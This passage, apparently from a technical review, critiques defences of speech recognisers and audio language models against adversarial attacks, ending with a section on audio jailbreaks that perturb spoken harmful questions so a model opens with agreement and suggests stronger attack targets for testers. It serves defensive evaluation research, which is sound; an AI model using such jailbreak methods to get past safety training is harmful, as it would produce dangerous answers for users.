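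Averaging over the randomness adds to an attack's computing time. On Wu and colleagues' graphics card, purifying and classifying a one-second clip took about one second. An attack with 100 steps and 50 draws per step runs the system 5,000 times. Without running draws in parallel, that would take about 85 minutes per clip, not counting the backward passes. Testers are therefore tempted to use fewer steps, fewer draws or gradients that are faster to compute, and each of these can make the defence look stronger than it is.

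### AudioPure and its adversarially trained baseline

For the baseline, Wu and colleagues trained the classifier with Chen and colleagues' recipe. They then attacked each system with up to 100 steps of PGD, limiting the perturbation either to a max norm of 0.002 per sample, as in training, or to a Euclidean norm of 0.253 overall. The table gives each system's accuracy. FAKEBOB is the query-based attack from the codec tests.

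| System | No attack | Max-norm, 10 steps | Max-norm, 100 steps | Euclidean, 100 steps | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 86% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 89% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| AudioPure on spectrograms | 99% | 92% | 71% | 49% | – |

AudioPure led adversarial training by 13 points under the max-norm attack and 19 under the Euclidean one. Wu and colleagues attribute the wider gap to adversarial training's weakness against attacks not used in training. A simpler partial explanation is that the Euclidean attacker can use every perturbation available to the max-norm attacker, and many more. A one-second clip has 16,000 samples, so moving every sample by the max-norm limit of 0.002 gives a Euclidean length of 0.002 × √16,000, or 0.253, which the Euclidean attack also allows. Any model should therefore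 do at least as badly against the best Euclidean attack as against the best max-norm attack.

Under the wider budget, accuracy fell by 6 points for adversarial training and by 22 for the spectrogram version of AudioPure, but it did not fall for the waveform version. The waveform version may be equally robust to both budgets, but the Euclidean attack may also have stopped making progress, because running it for more steps did not lower accuracy, which was 83% at 30 steps, 85% at 50 and 84% at 100.

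Other checks are more reassuring. AudioPure's accuracy levelled off after about 70 attack steps, and increasing the number of draws made little difference. With five diffusion steps, accuracy fell to zero at a limit of 0.05 per sample. But Wu and colleagues do not state how many draws per step they used for the main results. AudioPure's 13-point lead could disappear under a better-tuned attack, given that FeCo's accuracy fell by 25 points when Chen and colleagues tuned theirs. The adversarially trained model does not have AudioPure's randomness, so its 71% accuracy is probably closer to its true worst case than AudioPure's 84% is to its own.

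AudioPure also did not do better in every test. Against FAKEBOB, the adversarially trained model kept 92% accuracy and AudioPure 86%, although Wu and colleagues claim an advantage under black-box attacks too. On a second set of keywords, just ten steps of PGD reduced AudioPure's accuracy to 61%.

Wu and colleagues could also certify a smoothed version of their system, because a digit classifier has only ten possible answers. With heavy noise and 100,000 draws per clip, they guaranteed correct answers on 40% of clips for every perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 0.25, just under the budget in the table. The 40% is not a lower bound for the 84%, because the certified version uses far more noise and recognises only 45% of clips even without an attack.

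### Noising without denoising

Wu and colleagues also tried an ordinary denoising network without the random noising stage. Its accuracy was 98% on clean speech but fell to 1% under a 70-step PGD attack. Fine-tuning the network on adversarial examples raised its accuracy under attack to 41%. These results raise the question of how much AudioPure's denoising contributes to its robustness.

In July 2026, Bai, Chen and colleagues separated the two stages in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*. A speaker verifier decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Bai and colleagues measured its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Without a defence, a 50-step gradient attack with momentum raised this rate from 1.25% to 69.35% while changing each sample of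 the waveform by at most about 0.001 of full scale.

With one diffusion step, full AudioPure brought the rate under attack down to 3.85%. Noising alone brought it down to 4.05% and ran about 11 times as fast. Scaling the waveform as AudioPure does, but without adding noise, left the rate at 69.35%. Bai and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness comes from noising and that the slow denoising stage is largely unnecessary. They then built PnP, a network that learns what noise to add. One version, PnP-Gaussian, adds the learned noise, and another, PnP-Diff, mixes it in according to a diffusion schedule.

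The attacker in that experiment did not know about the purifier. The perturbations came from the unprotected verifier, and Bai and colleagues purified them afterwards. They later ran the same attack with gradients through the purifier and verifier together:

| Defence | No attack | Attacker unaware of the purifier | Attacker aware of the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
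| Plain noise, *σ* = 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Plain noise and AudioPure perform indistinguishably against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, but plain noise has four times AudioPure's error rate against an attacker who knows about it. The conclusion that noising provides most of the protection therefore holds only when the attacker doesn't account for the defence.

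The gap between AudioPure and plain noise could mean that denoising removes perturbations that survive the noise, or that the denoising network gives the attacker poor gradients. AudioPure's output is barely cleaner than speech with plain noise added, with a signal-to-distortion ratio of 12.49 dB against 12.42 dB. A tester could check whether poor gradients are the cause by running the recordings that defeated plain noise through AudioPure. If many of them also defeat AudioPure, the attack through the denoiser was too weak.

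Even the 41.60% needs checking, because the same adversarial recordings gave an error rate of only 2.40% when Bai and colleagues removed the noise from the system. A perturbation that fools the verifier only when noise is present may have been fitted to particular noise draws, so a fair test should use new ones. Bai and colleagues do not report how many draws the attack averaged over, and they tested the aware attacker with only one kind of attack, for 50 steps.

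### A purifier that decides when to act

A deepfake detector often tells synthetic speech from real speech by faint artefacts that a purifier might remove. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, October 2026) describes a system, DGAP, that therefore purifies strongly only when an input looks suspicious. DGAP lightly purifies each recording's spectrogram and compares the detector's scores before and after. If the detector now scores the recording as much less like real speech, DGAP purifies the original again at a much higher noise level. Otherwise, the detector receives the recording unchanged.

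In the main tests, the attacker knew the detector but not the purifier. Under max-norm PGD with a limit of 0.005 per sample, DGAP reduced the equal error rate from 61.92% to 4.25% for the AASIST detector and from 21.04% to 4.33% for the RawGAT-ST detector.

Kayhan and Yan then gave the attacker knowledge of the whole system, on a smaller sample of 120 synthetic and 120 real recordings. Backpropagating through the diffusion model required too much computation, so they used the straight-through estimator for all of DGAP, averaged over eight draws, and ran the attack for 20 steps. The error rate rose to 25.00% for AASIST and 13.33% for RawGAT-ST. Simply rounding the samples gave AASIST a lower error rate of 16.67%.

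The attack worked mainly by avoiding the strong purification. DGAP flagged more than 90% of adversarial recordings from the unaware attacker but only about a third of those from the aware attacker. Most of the aware attacker's unflagged recordings changed the detector's score by just less than the threshold.

A stronger attack looks feasible. Kayhan and Yan's attacker maximised only the detector's final score, so the gradient did not favour a small difference between the two scores. Adding a loss for that difference would target the gate directly, much as Tramèr and colleagues wrote a loss for the speech detector they broke. The 20 steps may also have been too few for RawGAT-ST, since the main tests used 100 steps against that detector even without a defence. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or draws could raise the error rates.

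The running time explains why they stopped there. Light purification took about 6 seconds per recording for AASIST, and strong purification took about 42. Twenty steps with eight draws each require 160 runs, which would take roughly two hours if DGAP flagged the recording every time and the runs were done one after another. They did not run the adaptive test on the third detector, which DGAP had protected least well in the main tests.

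## Adversarially trained Whisper models tested with transferred attacks

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small, which has 244 million parameters. They computed every attack on the original, undefended Whisper-small and then tested the trained versions on the perturbed audio. AudioPure, PnP and DGAP, by contrast, each faced at least one attack through the finished defence. Liao and colleagues assumed an attacker who can download the public Whisper weights but has no access to a private model built from them. Their results don't show how well the trained models would withstand an attacker who has the trained models' weights.

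### The four training methods

Liao and colleagues name four methods without explaining them, and cite three earlier works for the four.

*Cross-entropy adversarial training* is the min-max procedure of Mądry and colleagues with Whisper's ordinary loss. Whisper writes a transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the loss adds up how improbable it finds each correct token *y*ₜ, given the perturbed audio *x* + *δ* and the correct tokens before it:

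$$L=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x+\delta)$$

*Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (2023) applies the same procedure to recognisers that use the connectionist temporal classification loss.

*Dynamic margin weighting* appears to build on a 2021 paper about image classifiers. The method in that paper measures the gap between the probability of the right class and that of the most probable wrong class, and gives more weight in training to examples where an attack has made the gap small or negative.

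*Translation-invariant training* takes its name from a 2019 paper describing an attack that smooths the gradient so that the perturbation still works when the image shifts slightly. The training presumably uses perturbations of this kind.

None of the three works is an obvious source for *decoding-trajectory training*. The name suggests an attack on the sequence of tokens that Whisper produces as it decodes, but Liao and colleagues don't say so.

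They also leave out the perturbation limit used in training, so readers cannot tell whether their test attacks stayed within that limit.

### Word error rates on LibriSpeech

The test used 999 LibriSpeech recordings. PGD ran for 50 steps and could change each sample by up to 0.02 of full scale, ten times the limit in the speaker-recognition tests. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

| Attack | Undefended | Cross-entropy | Decoding trajectory | Margin weighting | Translation-invariant | AudioPure | WaveGuard |
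|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.72 | 5.70 | 5.86 | 5.81 | 6.17 | 6.76 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 8.69 | 8.13 | 9.61 | 9.80 | 8.38 | 15.47 |
| SlothSpeech | 39.50 | 9.38 | 8.71 | 9.26 | 9.38 | 8.70 | 14.98 |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52 | 6.11 | 6.09 | 5.94 | 6.04 | 6.80 | 7.62 |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65 | 16.20 | 16.98 | 16.86 | 16.85 | 27.33 | 32.25 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84 | 30.29 | 30.91 | 34.48 | 39.14 | 42.38 | 55.36 |
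| Feature attack | 75.43 | 71.26 | 67.23 | 70.61 | 70.63 | 70.86 | 57.03 |

Judged by PGD alone, cross-entropy training looks almost completely successful. It cuts the error rate under attack from 61.06% to 8.69% and raises the error rate on clean speech by about one percentage point. The other three methods do about as well, so the uncertainty about how they work matters little here.

The largest drop, for the attack from *Muting Whisper* (2024), is also the least informative. The attack adds a short sound to the start of the recording, which makes Whisper end its transcript immediately. *Muting Whisper* optimises the sound on one model with frozen weights, using 120 passes through the training data for Whisper-small. For the smaller base models, finding a sound that worked well enough took two or three random starting points. A sound fitted this closely to one set of weights can easily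 fail after retraining, and an attacker with the new weights would optimise another.

### Why 8.69% does not measure white-box robustness

Write *g*ᵤ for the gradient of the undefended model's loss with respect to the audio, and *g*_d for the defended model's. A small perturbation *δ* raises the defended model's loss by about *δ* · *g*_d, an approximation that Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) also use in *TransferBreaker*, a paper on adversarially fine-tuned recognisers. A white-box attacker moves every sample by *ε* in the direction of its own slope and gains *ε* times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. An attacker who has only the undefended model must take the directions from *g*ᵤ, and gains

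$$\varepsilon\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g_{u,i})\,g_{d,i}=(2p-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_i|g_{d,i}|$$

Here *p* is the share of the defended gradient's total size that falls on samples where the two gradients have the same sign. If *p* is 0.55, the transferred perturbation changes the loss only a tenth as much as a white-box step would. PGD takes many steps, so the exact fraction changes, but every step is weakened for the same reason.

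Adversarial fine-tuning probably makes the handicap worse. It starts from the public weights, so the first perturbations it trains on are close to those later used in a transfer test. The model learns to resist those perturbations in particular, and may remain sensitive in directions that can only be found using its own gradient.

Transferred attacks on speech recognisers were also unreliable before anyone defended Whisper. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, found that most attempts to transfer gradient-based audio attacks had failed, whereas image attacks transfer readily. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, saw only limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a newer Transformer recogniser. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites an experiment in which targeted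 attacks didn't transfer even between two copies of DeepSpeech2 that differed only in their random training seed. An undefended recogniser can therefore score well against a transferred attack.

Liao and colleagues did not run the same files through a Whisper-small fine-tuned on ordinary speech, so their test doesn't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of retraining in general. Nafez and colleagues ran this control on the larger Whisper-medium. Under attacks transferred from the public model, an ordinarily fine-tuned Polish version had a word error rate of 86.7%, compared with 44.0% for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore probably accounts for much of the drop that Liao and colleagues measured.

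Liao and colleagues' PGD attack was also weak against the model it was computed on, where it reached a word error rate of 61.06%. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran PGD directly on the multilingual Whisper-small and reached 89.8% with a limit of 0.005 per sample. The comparison is rough because they used 200 steps, a different decoder setting and only 75 recordings. Still, Liao and colleagues' limit was four times as large, so their attack should have produced a higher error rate than it did.

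### Attacks that transfer better

The other waveform attacks in the table show how much of the apparent robustness depends on the choice of attack. MI-FGSM is PGD with momentum. VMI-FGSM also corrects each step using gradients sampled at random points around the current audio. Both smooth out directions that raise the loss only at one point on one model, so the remaining directions are more likely to work on another model.

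VMI-FGSM causes an error rate barely one percentage point higher than MI-FGSM does on the undefended model, but almost twice as high on the defended cross-entropy version (30.29% against 16.20%). Both attacks were tested on the same defended model and differed only in how well they transferred.

MI-FGSM and PGD had the same limit per sample, so the worst-case error rate at that limit is at least the 16.20% found with MI-FGSM, not just the 8.69% found with PGD. Part of the increase may come from louder noise, because momentum pushes more samples to the limit. UTMOS, an automatic speech-quality score, fell from 3.76 for clean speech to 3.31 under PGD and 2.52 under MI-FGSM. It was 2.53 under VMI-FGSM, so loudness is unlikely to explain that attack's advantage over MI-FGSM.

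The VMI-FGSM figures need checking, however. Liao and colleagues repeated the experiment in Mandarin, with retrained models and character error rates instead of word error rates. For all four trained models, AudioPure, WaveGuard and a low-pass filter, the Mandarin VMI-FGSM figure is 1.032 times the English one, to within 0.01 of a point. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce this match by chance. Oddly, AudioPure's Mandarin error rate is also lower under Muting Whisper (5.96%) than on clean speech (27.67%). These may be clerical errors, but someone should rerun VMI-FGSM before relying on the 30.29%. The MI-FGSM figures don't have this fixed ratio, and they are enough by themselves to show that PGD understated the damage.

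### White-box tests of trained Whisper and wav2vec models

In October 2026, Nafez and colleagues published a direct comparison of transferred and white-box attacks on adversarially trained versions of Whisper-medium and wav2vec2, a speech model that learns mostly from unlabelled audio. They fine-tuned the models on Polish and Portuguese speech in three ways:

- *Standard* adversarial fine-tuning runs the training attack against the model as it learns.
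- *Base-only* fine-tuning always runs the training attack against the frozen public model.
- *TransferBreaker* mixes perturbations from the public model with others computed from both models' gradients. It also penalises the encoder when its output for perturbed audio differs from the public encoder's output for clean audio.

The attack used 50 steps of PGD with momentum and kept the signal-to-noise ratio at or above 27 dB. The table gives word error rates in per cent, first for attacks computed on the public model and then for attacks computed on the adversarially trained model itself.

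| Model and language | Standard, transferred | Standard, white-box | Base-only, transferred | Base-only, white-box | TransferBreaker, transferred | TransferBreaker, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Polish | 44.0 | 57.0 | 22.4 | 65.8 | 24.2 | 57.5 |
| Whisper-medium, Portuguese | 42.9 | 57.8 | 19.6 | 64.7 | 21.7 | 58.3 |
| wav2vec2, Polish | 33.7 | 54.1 | 24.0 | 61.9 | 24.8 | 54.5 |
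| wav2vec2, Portuguese | 41.9 | 61.6 | 32.7 | 69.8 | 32.7 | 61.0 |

In every row, base-only training has the lowest or tied for lowest error rate under transferred attacks and the highest under white-box attacks. Anyone testing only with transferred attacks would therefore have picked the least robust model as the best. For Portuguese Whisper, the base-only model's error rate rises from 19.6% under transferred attacks to 64.7% when the attacker has the weights.

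Transferred attacks also do more damage as the surrogate becomes more similar to the target. For the Polish Whisper model trained with TransferBreaker, the error rate was 24.2% when the attack was computed on the public model. It rose to 44.1% when the attacker trained a surrogate in the same way on other public recordings, and to 48.6% when the surrogate used the target's own training data with a different random seed. The white-box attack reached 57.5%. Liao and colleagues could have made their transfer test much harder by computing the attacks on one of their trained models and testing the others on them.

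Standard adversarial training still helped. The Polish Whisper model trained this way had a word error rate of 57.0% under the white-box attack, while an ordinarily fine-tuned one had 86.7% under the weaker transferred attack. Even so, a transcript with a 57.0% error rate is of little use. The white-box error rates may also be too low, because Nafez and colleagues ran only this one attack with white-box access, and in their transfer tests 1,000-step PGD raised the Portuguese Whisper model's error rate from 21.7% to 25.3%.

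In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026), Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues tested trained encoders more thoroughly, but on classification instead of transcription. They trained wav2vec2 and two similar encoders so that the output of every hidden layer changes little under attack. They then froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on top for tasks such as keyword spotting. They counted a recording as robust only if the system classified it correctly under each of four white-box attacks at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. Two of the attacks targeted the defence itself, by shrinking the classifier's margin or by moving the combined output of the hidden layers as far as possible.

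For wav2vec2, the method raised robust accuracy from 5.5% to 67.4% on keywords and from 0.5% to 37.7% on speaker identification. For identifying what a spoken command means, robust accuracy was 73.1% under a standard PGD-type attack and 66.7% under all four attacks together. Mousavi and colleagues also checked that extra steps and restarts did not lower accuracy further. Three researchers worked on both this paper and *TransferBreaker*, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

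White-box tests of adversarially trained recognisers predate 2026. *MIXPGD* (2023) reports results for white-box and transferred attacks separately, and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) gives the attacker the weights of both the recogniser and its denoiser.

A white-box test of the four Whisper-small models would take little computing time. Liao and colleagues needed about ten seconds per recording for their 50-step attack, or 2.8 hours on one graphics card for the whole test set. Direct PGD with the same number of steps should be faster because it leaves out two of the networks in that attack. A tester could start it once from random noise and once from the VMI-FGSM perturbation, and keep the worse transcript for each recording. The result would be at least as damaging as the transferred attack.

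The results would also help interpret the existing figures. If white-box attacks raised the error rate only slightly above 30%, the models would be considerably more robust than those of Nafez and colleagues appear to be, although the languages and budgets differ. If PGD from random noise raised the error rate less than the transferred VMI-FGSM files did, the trained models would probably be masking their gradients. If the error rate approached 60%, most of the robustness suggested by the 8.69% figure would have come from the choice of surrogate.

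### An attack through speech features and a vocoder

Liao and colleagues' own attack barely loses strength on the trained models. It doesn't add noise to the waveform. A frozen speech encoder, WavLM, converts the recording *x* into features *E*(*x*), the attack changes the features by *δ*, and a frozen vocoder *V* turns them back into sound:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=V\big(E(x)+\delta\big),\qquad \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert E(x)\rVert}\le 0.1$$

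The attack adjusts *δ* for 50 steps to make the correct transcript improbable for the undefended Whisper-small. One penalty discourages features that jitter over time, and another discourages extra energy above 6,000 Hz. The attack produces a word error rate of 75.43% on the undefended model and 67% to 71% on the adversarially trained ones. These rates are on average 36.2 percentage points higher than those from VMI-FGSM, the most damaging of the other attacks.

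This result does not refute a claim of robustness to small changes in the waveform. The limit of 0.1 applies to WavLM's features, not to the audio samples. A vocoder changes the samples a great deal even when *δ* is zero, because it doesn't reproduce the original phase. For example, a pure tone delayed by a quarter of a cycle sounds the same, but the difference between the two waveforms is about 1.4 times as large as the tone itself, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of −3 dB. Liao and colleagues report no signal-to-noise ratio for their adversarial audio, but that audio almost certainly falls far outside the limit in their PGD test.

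The attack shows that this limit poorly describes what a listener would fail to notice. This conclusion requires that the attack, rather than the resynthesis, causes the errors and that people still hear the original words.

For the first condition, Liao and colleagues removed the attack loss but kept the penalties, and the word error rate fell to 6.6%. This nearly isolates the effect of resynthesis, though the penalties could still alter the features slightly. They appear to have run this test only on the undefended model. The trained models might transcribe vocoded speech less accurately, so each needs the same control with *δ* set to zero. Resynthesis would still have to raise the error rate far more on those models than on the undefended one to explain a rate of 71.26%.

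The second condition matters because an attack on phonetic features could change the spoken words, in which case the recogniser would be right to transcribe something else. Ten volunteers transcribed the adversarial audio with a word error rate of 5.47%, so the words were still intact. The volunteers also judged 86% of the pairs of clean and adversarial clips indistinguishable. Liao and colleagues don't mention testing pairs of identical clips, which would have shown how often listeners report a difference that isn't there. When they played the adversarial audio through a loudspeaker and recorded it with smartphones, the recogniser's word error rate was 78.23%, against 7.45% for clean speech played the same way.

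The same attack, again made without any knowledge of the defence, left AudioPure with a word error rate of 70.86%. AudioPure adds a small amount of noise that can mask faint perturbations, but resynthesised speech has no faint perturbation to mask. WaveGuard's 57.03% is harder to interpret because WaveGuard is a detector, and Liao and colleagues don't report how many of these recordings it flagged.

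Nobody has reported whether adversarial training on resynthesised speech would help. The full attack takes ten seconds per recording, which is slow for training, but a version with fewer steps would be practical to try.

### Earlier evidence on noise and adversarial robustness

Before researchers began training Whisper against attacks, some hoped that its robustness to ordinary noise would also protect it from attacks. Olivier and Raj tested this in 2022 with white-box attacks on undefended Whisper models, and compared these models with a SpeechBrain recogniser trained on far less speech. The table gives word error rates in per cent. The white noise was as loud as the speech, whereas a PGD perturbation at 40 dB has only a hundredth of the speech's amplitude.

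| Model | No noise | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Whisper-small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Whisper-large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

Whisper-small is far more robust to random noise than the similarly sized SpeechBrain model, but no more robust to PGD. PGD searches for the direction that raises the loss most, and random noise rarely points that way. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) found a similar pattern across more models. Whisper was among the most robust to ordinary disturbances, but the wav2vec models were more robust to attacks tailored to each recording.

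Randomised smoothing cut Whisper-base's word error rate under the 35 dB attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised it on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

Olivier and Raj also attacked Whisper's language detection. They used 30 steps of PGD at 45 dB to make Whisper-medium misidentify the language, and its word error rate on Armenian and Lithuanian rose above 100%. Adversarial training on the transcript loss may not protect language detection, so a white-box test of a trained multilingual Whisper should attack it too.

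Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested whether training on noisy speech makes a recogniser harder to attack. They trained each of four architectures once on clean speech, once on speech at varied speeds, and once on speech with varied speeds, background noise and echo. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack directly on each trained model, using 300 recordings and up to 3,000 steps.

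For one architecture, training with the full mix of noise lowered the attack success rate from 88.3% to 74.0%, and the perturbation had to be about 3 dB louder. For a second, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 96.0%. The wav2vec and Transformer models transcribed the attacker's phrase every time, with or without noise augmentation. For wav2vec, varying the speed alone forced the attacker to make the perturbation about 6 dB louder, while the full mix made no difference. In most of the tests, noise augmentation only meant that a successful attack had to be slightly louder, though Pizzi and colleagues conclude that it improves adversarial robustness.

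## Adversarial training of a speech language model against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a request it should refuse. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) trained two audio language models to refuse harmful spoken questions even when an attacker has perturbed the sound. They attacked the finished models with full access to the weights, whereas Liao and colleagues tested their Whisper models only with transferred attacks.

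### The attack in SpeechGuard

The attack came from *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), earlier work at Amazon by several of the same researchers. It perturbed recordings of harmful questions so that the model would begin its reply by agreeing, for instance with "Sure, here is how to rob a bank". A language model chooses each token based partly on those it has already written, so a reply that opens this way tends to continue with the harmful answer.

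They used PGD for up to 100 steps on four models of their own and stopped as soon as a reply was both unsafe and relevant to the question. The attack succeeded on 93% to 97% of the questions that the models had handled safely before. The perturbations averaged 62 to 68 dB below the speech, or less than a thousandth of its amplitude. Random noise succeeded on at most 7.3%.

Peri and colleagues then tried adding white noise to every recording as a defence. For one model, noise 24 dB below the speech cut the attack success rate from 90.9% to 2.5%. An attacker who knew about the noise and took steps ten times as large raised the rate to 68.2%, but the perturbation averaged only 10 dB below the speech, which is easy to hear. This attack also stopped at 100 steps, and they acknowledged that a longer one might succeed more often. They considered adversarial training impractical for language models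 because of the computation it needs.

### Alternating harmful and benign questions

Alexos and colleagues reduced computation by attacking only a small part of the training data. Each model consists of a speech encoder (a 24-layer conformer, which combines convolution with attention), a small convolutional network that shortens the encoder's output, and a FLAN-T5 language model with 800 million or 3 billion parameters.

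Each model first learned to transcribe 960 hours of LibriSpeech and then to answer 160,000 benign spoken questions, about 150 hours of synthetic speech. This gave the base model. Adversarial training followed for 100 epochs (passes through a training set), which alternated between two kinds:

1. In an adversarial epoch, the developer takes each of 6,600 harmful recordings, about four hours of synthetic speech, and runs PGD on the current model to make an agreeing reply probable. A weight update then makes a refusal more probable on the perturbed recording.
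2. In an ordinary epoch, the model trains on benign questions and helpful answers, without any attack.

With 50 PGD steps per recording, the attack takes 330,000 gradient computations per epoch of adversarial training. Attacking all the benign speech as well would take another eight million.

In symbols, with *y*_aff for the agreeing reply and *y*_ref for the refusal, an adversarial epoch works as follows:

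$$x_{i+1}=x_i-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_i),y_{\text{aff}})\big),\qquad \min_\theta\;L\big(f_\theta(x_N),\,y_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The attacker and the developer use different losses here. In the min-max formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker maximises the same loss that the developer minimises, and Danskin's theorem depends on that. This attack searches for audio that makes one agreeing sentence probable. It can miss audio that makes a refusal improbable in some other way, in which case the model never trains on that audio.

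The prose description is a better guide for reimplementing the method than the printed objective or the pseudocode, which each contain an error. The overall objective has the agreeing reply where the refusal belongs, so minimising it would train the model to comply. The pseudocode uses the correct reply, but it starts an adversarial epoch whenever the epoch number is divisible by a parameter that Alexos and colleagues set to 1, so the benign epochs would never run.

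### Steps without a limit

Standard PGD ends each step by bringing the perturbation back within a fixed size limit. Alexos and colleagues omitted this step because, they wrote, the perturbation was barely perceptible anyway, with a signal-to-noise ratio above 50 dB.

The 50 dB figure is hard to reconcile with their main test, which used a step size of 0.001. If samples run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in audio code, the first step changes nearly every sample by 0.001. The speech would need a root-mean-square level of about 0.32 to stay 50 dB above that change, and ordinary recordings are much quieter. For a sentence at 0.046, the level used in an earlier example, the ratio is 33 dB after one step. After 50 steps it would be about 16 dB if the signs of the steps varied at random, and −1 dB if they never changed. The 50 dB figure probably describes attacks with smaller steps, since *SpeechGuard*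 used 0.00001.

Loud perturbations are harder to resist than faint ones, so their loudness doesn't weaken the results. But without a stated perturbation budget, another researcher can't run a stronger attack within the same limits. The number of steps and the step size also determine both how thoroughly the attack searches and how much it can change the audio.

The table gives the larger model's safety rate after 50 steps. The safety rate is the share of harmful questions for which a second language model, acting as judge, did not label the reply unsafe. The safety-tuned version trained on the same harmful questions and refusals, but without perturbations.

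| Step size | Furthest a sample can move | Base | Safety-tuned | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 59.1% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.00005 | 0.0025 | 41.5% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 40.9% | 78.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 28.8% | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| 0.0005 | 0.025 | 16.7% | 60.6% | 77.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 12.1% | 48.5% | 71.2% |

Adversarial training has the highest safety rate in every row, and its lead over safety tuning grows from 3 percentage points without an attack to almost 23 at the largest step size. But all three safety rates were still falling in the last row, so larger steps would probably have lowered them further.

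### How much benign speech to mix in

Alexos and colleagues also varied the amount of benign speech in the adversarial training. These results use a step size of 0.001 and 50 steps. Relevance is the share of replies that the judge rated as pertinent to the question, and the last column gives the average number of steps a successful attack took.

| Language model | Training | Benign speech | Safety rate | Relevance | Steps |
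|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | Base | 150 hours | 4.5% | 53% | 5 |
| 800 million | Safety-tuned | 150 hours | 7.6% | 69% | 13 |
| 800 million | Adversarial | 25 hours | 25.8% | 75% | 18 |
| 800 million | Adversarial | 50 hours | 33.3% | 79% | 19 |
| 800 million | Adversarial | 150 hours | 19.7% | 81% | 14 |
| 3 billion | Base | 150 hours | 12.1% | 78% | 8 |
| 3 billion | Safety-tuned | 150 hours | 48.5% | 83% | 17 |
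| 3 billion | Adversarial | 25 hours | 18.2% | 77% | 19 |
| 3 billion | Adversarial | 50 hours | 60.6% | 84% | 23 |
| 3 billion | Adversarial | 150 hours | 71.2% | 86% | 19 |

Even the best version of the smaller model gives an unsafe reply to two questions in three. The larger model's safety depends heavily on the amount of benign speech in the training mix. With only 25 hours, adversarial training left it far less safe than ordinary safety tuning did. Alexos and colleagues write that the adversarially trained model beats all other methods on every metric, which is true for the best mix but not for the one with 25 hours of benign speech.

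They also present the steps column as evidence that the defence makes attacks take more computing. For the larger model, the average rises only from 17 to 19 steps, which adds a few seconds at most. The defence's main benefit is that fewer attacks succeed.

A model can reach a high safety rate by refusing everything. The relevance metric doesn't detect this, at least as *SpeechGuard* defined it, because a refusal on safety grounds counts as a relevant reply. *SpeechGuard* therefore also checked whether its models gave useful answers to 100 benign questions. Alexos and colleagues report no such figure for their 71.2% result, so it is unknown how many benign questions their model wrongly refuses.

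### How strong the test was

Alexos and colleagues did three things that other tests of trained speech models leave out. They attacked each finished model using its own gradients, which avoids the weakness of attacks transferred from another model. They included a safety-tuned baseline, which separates the effect of training with perturbations from the effect of showing the model harmful questions and refusals. They also varied the number of steps and the step size.

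They report that the attack levels off at 100 steps for most models and conclude that it had converged. This is limited support for the headline figures, which come from 50 steps. The plot also ends at 100 steps, so it doesn't show whether the curves stay flat. Because each step can move the audio further from the original, a working attack should keep succeeding on more questions. If a model stays safe on many questions however far the audio moves, the attack's search may be stuck in a bad region or misled by the gradient. It's also possible that the search is working but the noise drowns out the question, so the model can't answer it. Listening to the failed attempts would help to tell these explanations apart.

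The larger model was also tested with the same attack used to train it, which took 50 steps of size 0.001 towards an agreeing reply. The smaller model was trained against 30 steps. Testing with the training attack tends to overstate robustness. Alexos and colleagues do not report using random starting points, restarts, another loss or another kind of perturbation.

The single type of target reply may matter most. A model trained this way learns to refuse when perturbed audio makes "Sure" a likely opening, but it need not learn to withhold harmful answers that begin differently. *SpeechGuard* includes replies that first call the request unethical and then explain how to carry it out. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism of adversarial training for text models, where the perturbations tend to produce similar harmful behaviour and leave the model exposed to other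 kinds. A tester could use the base model's own harmful answer to each question as the target, or lower the probability of every common refusal without targeting a particular reply.

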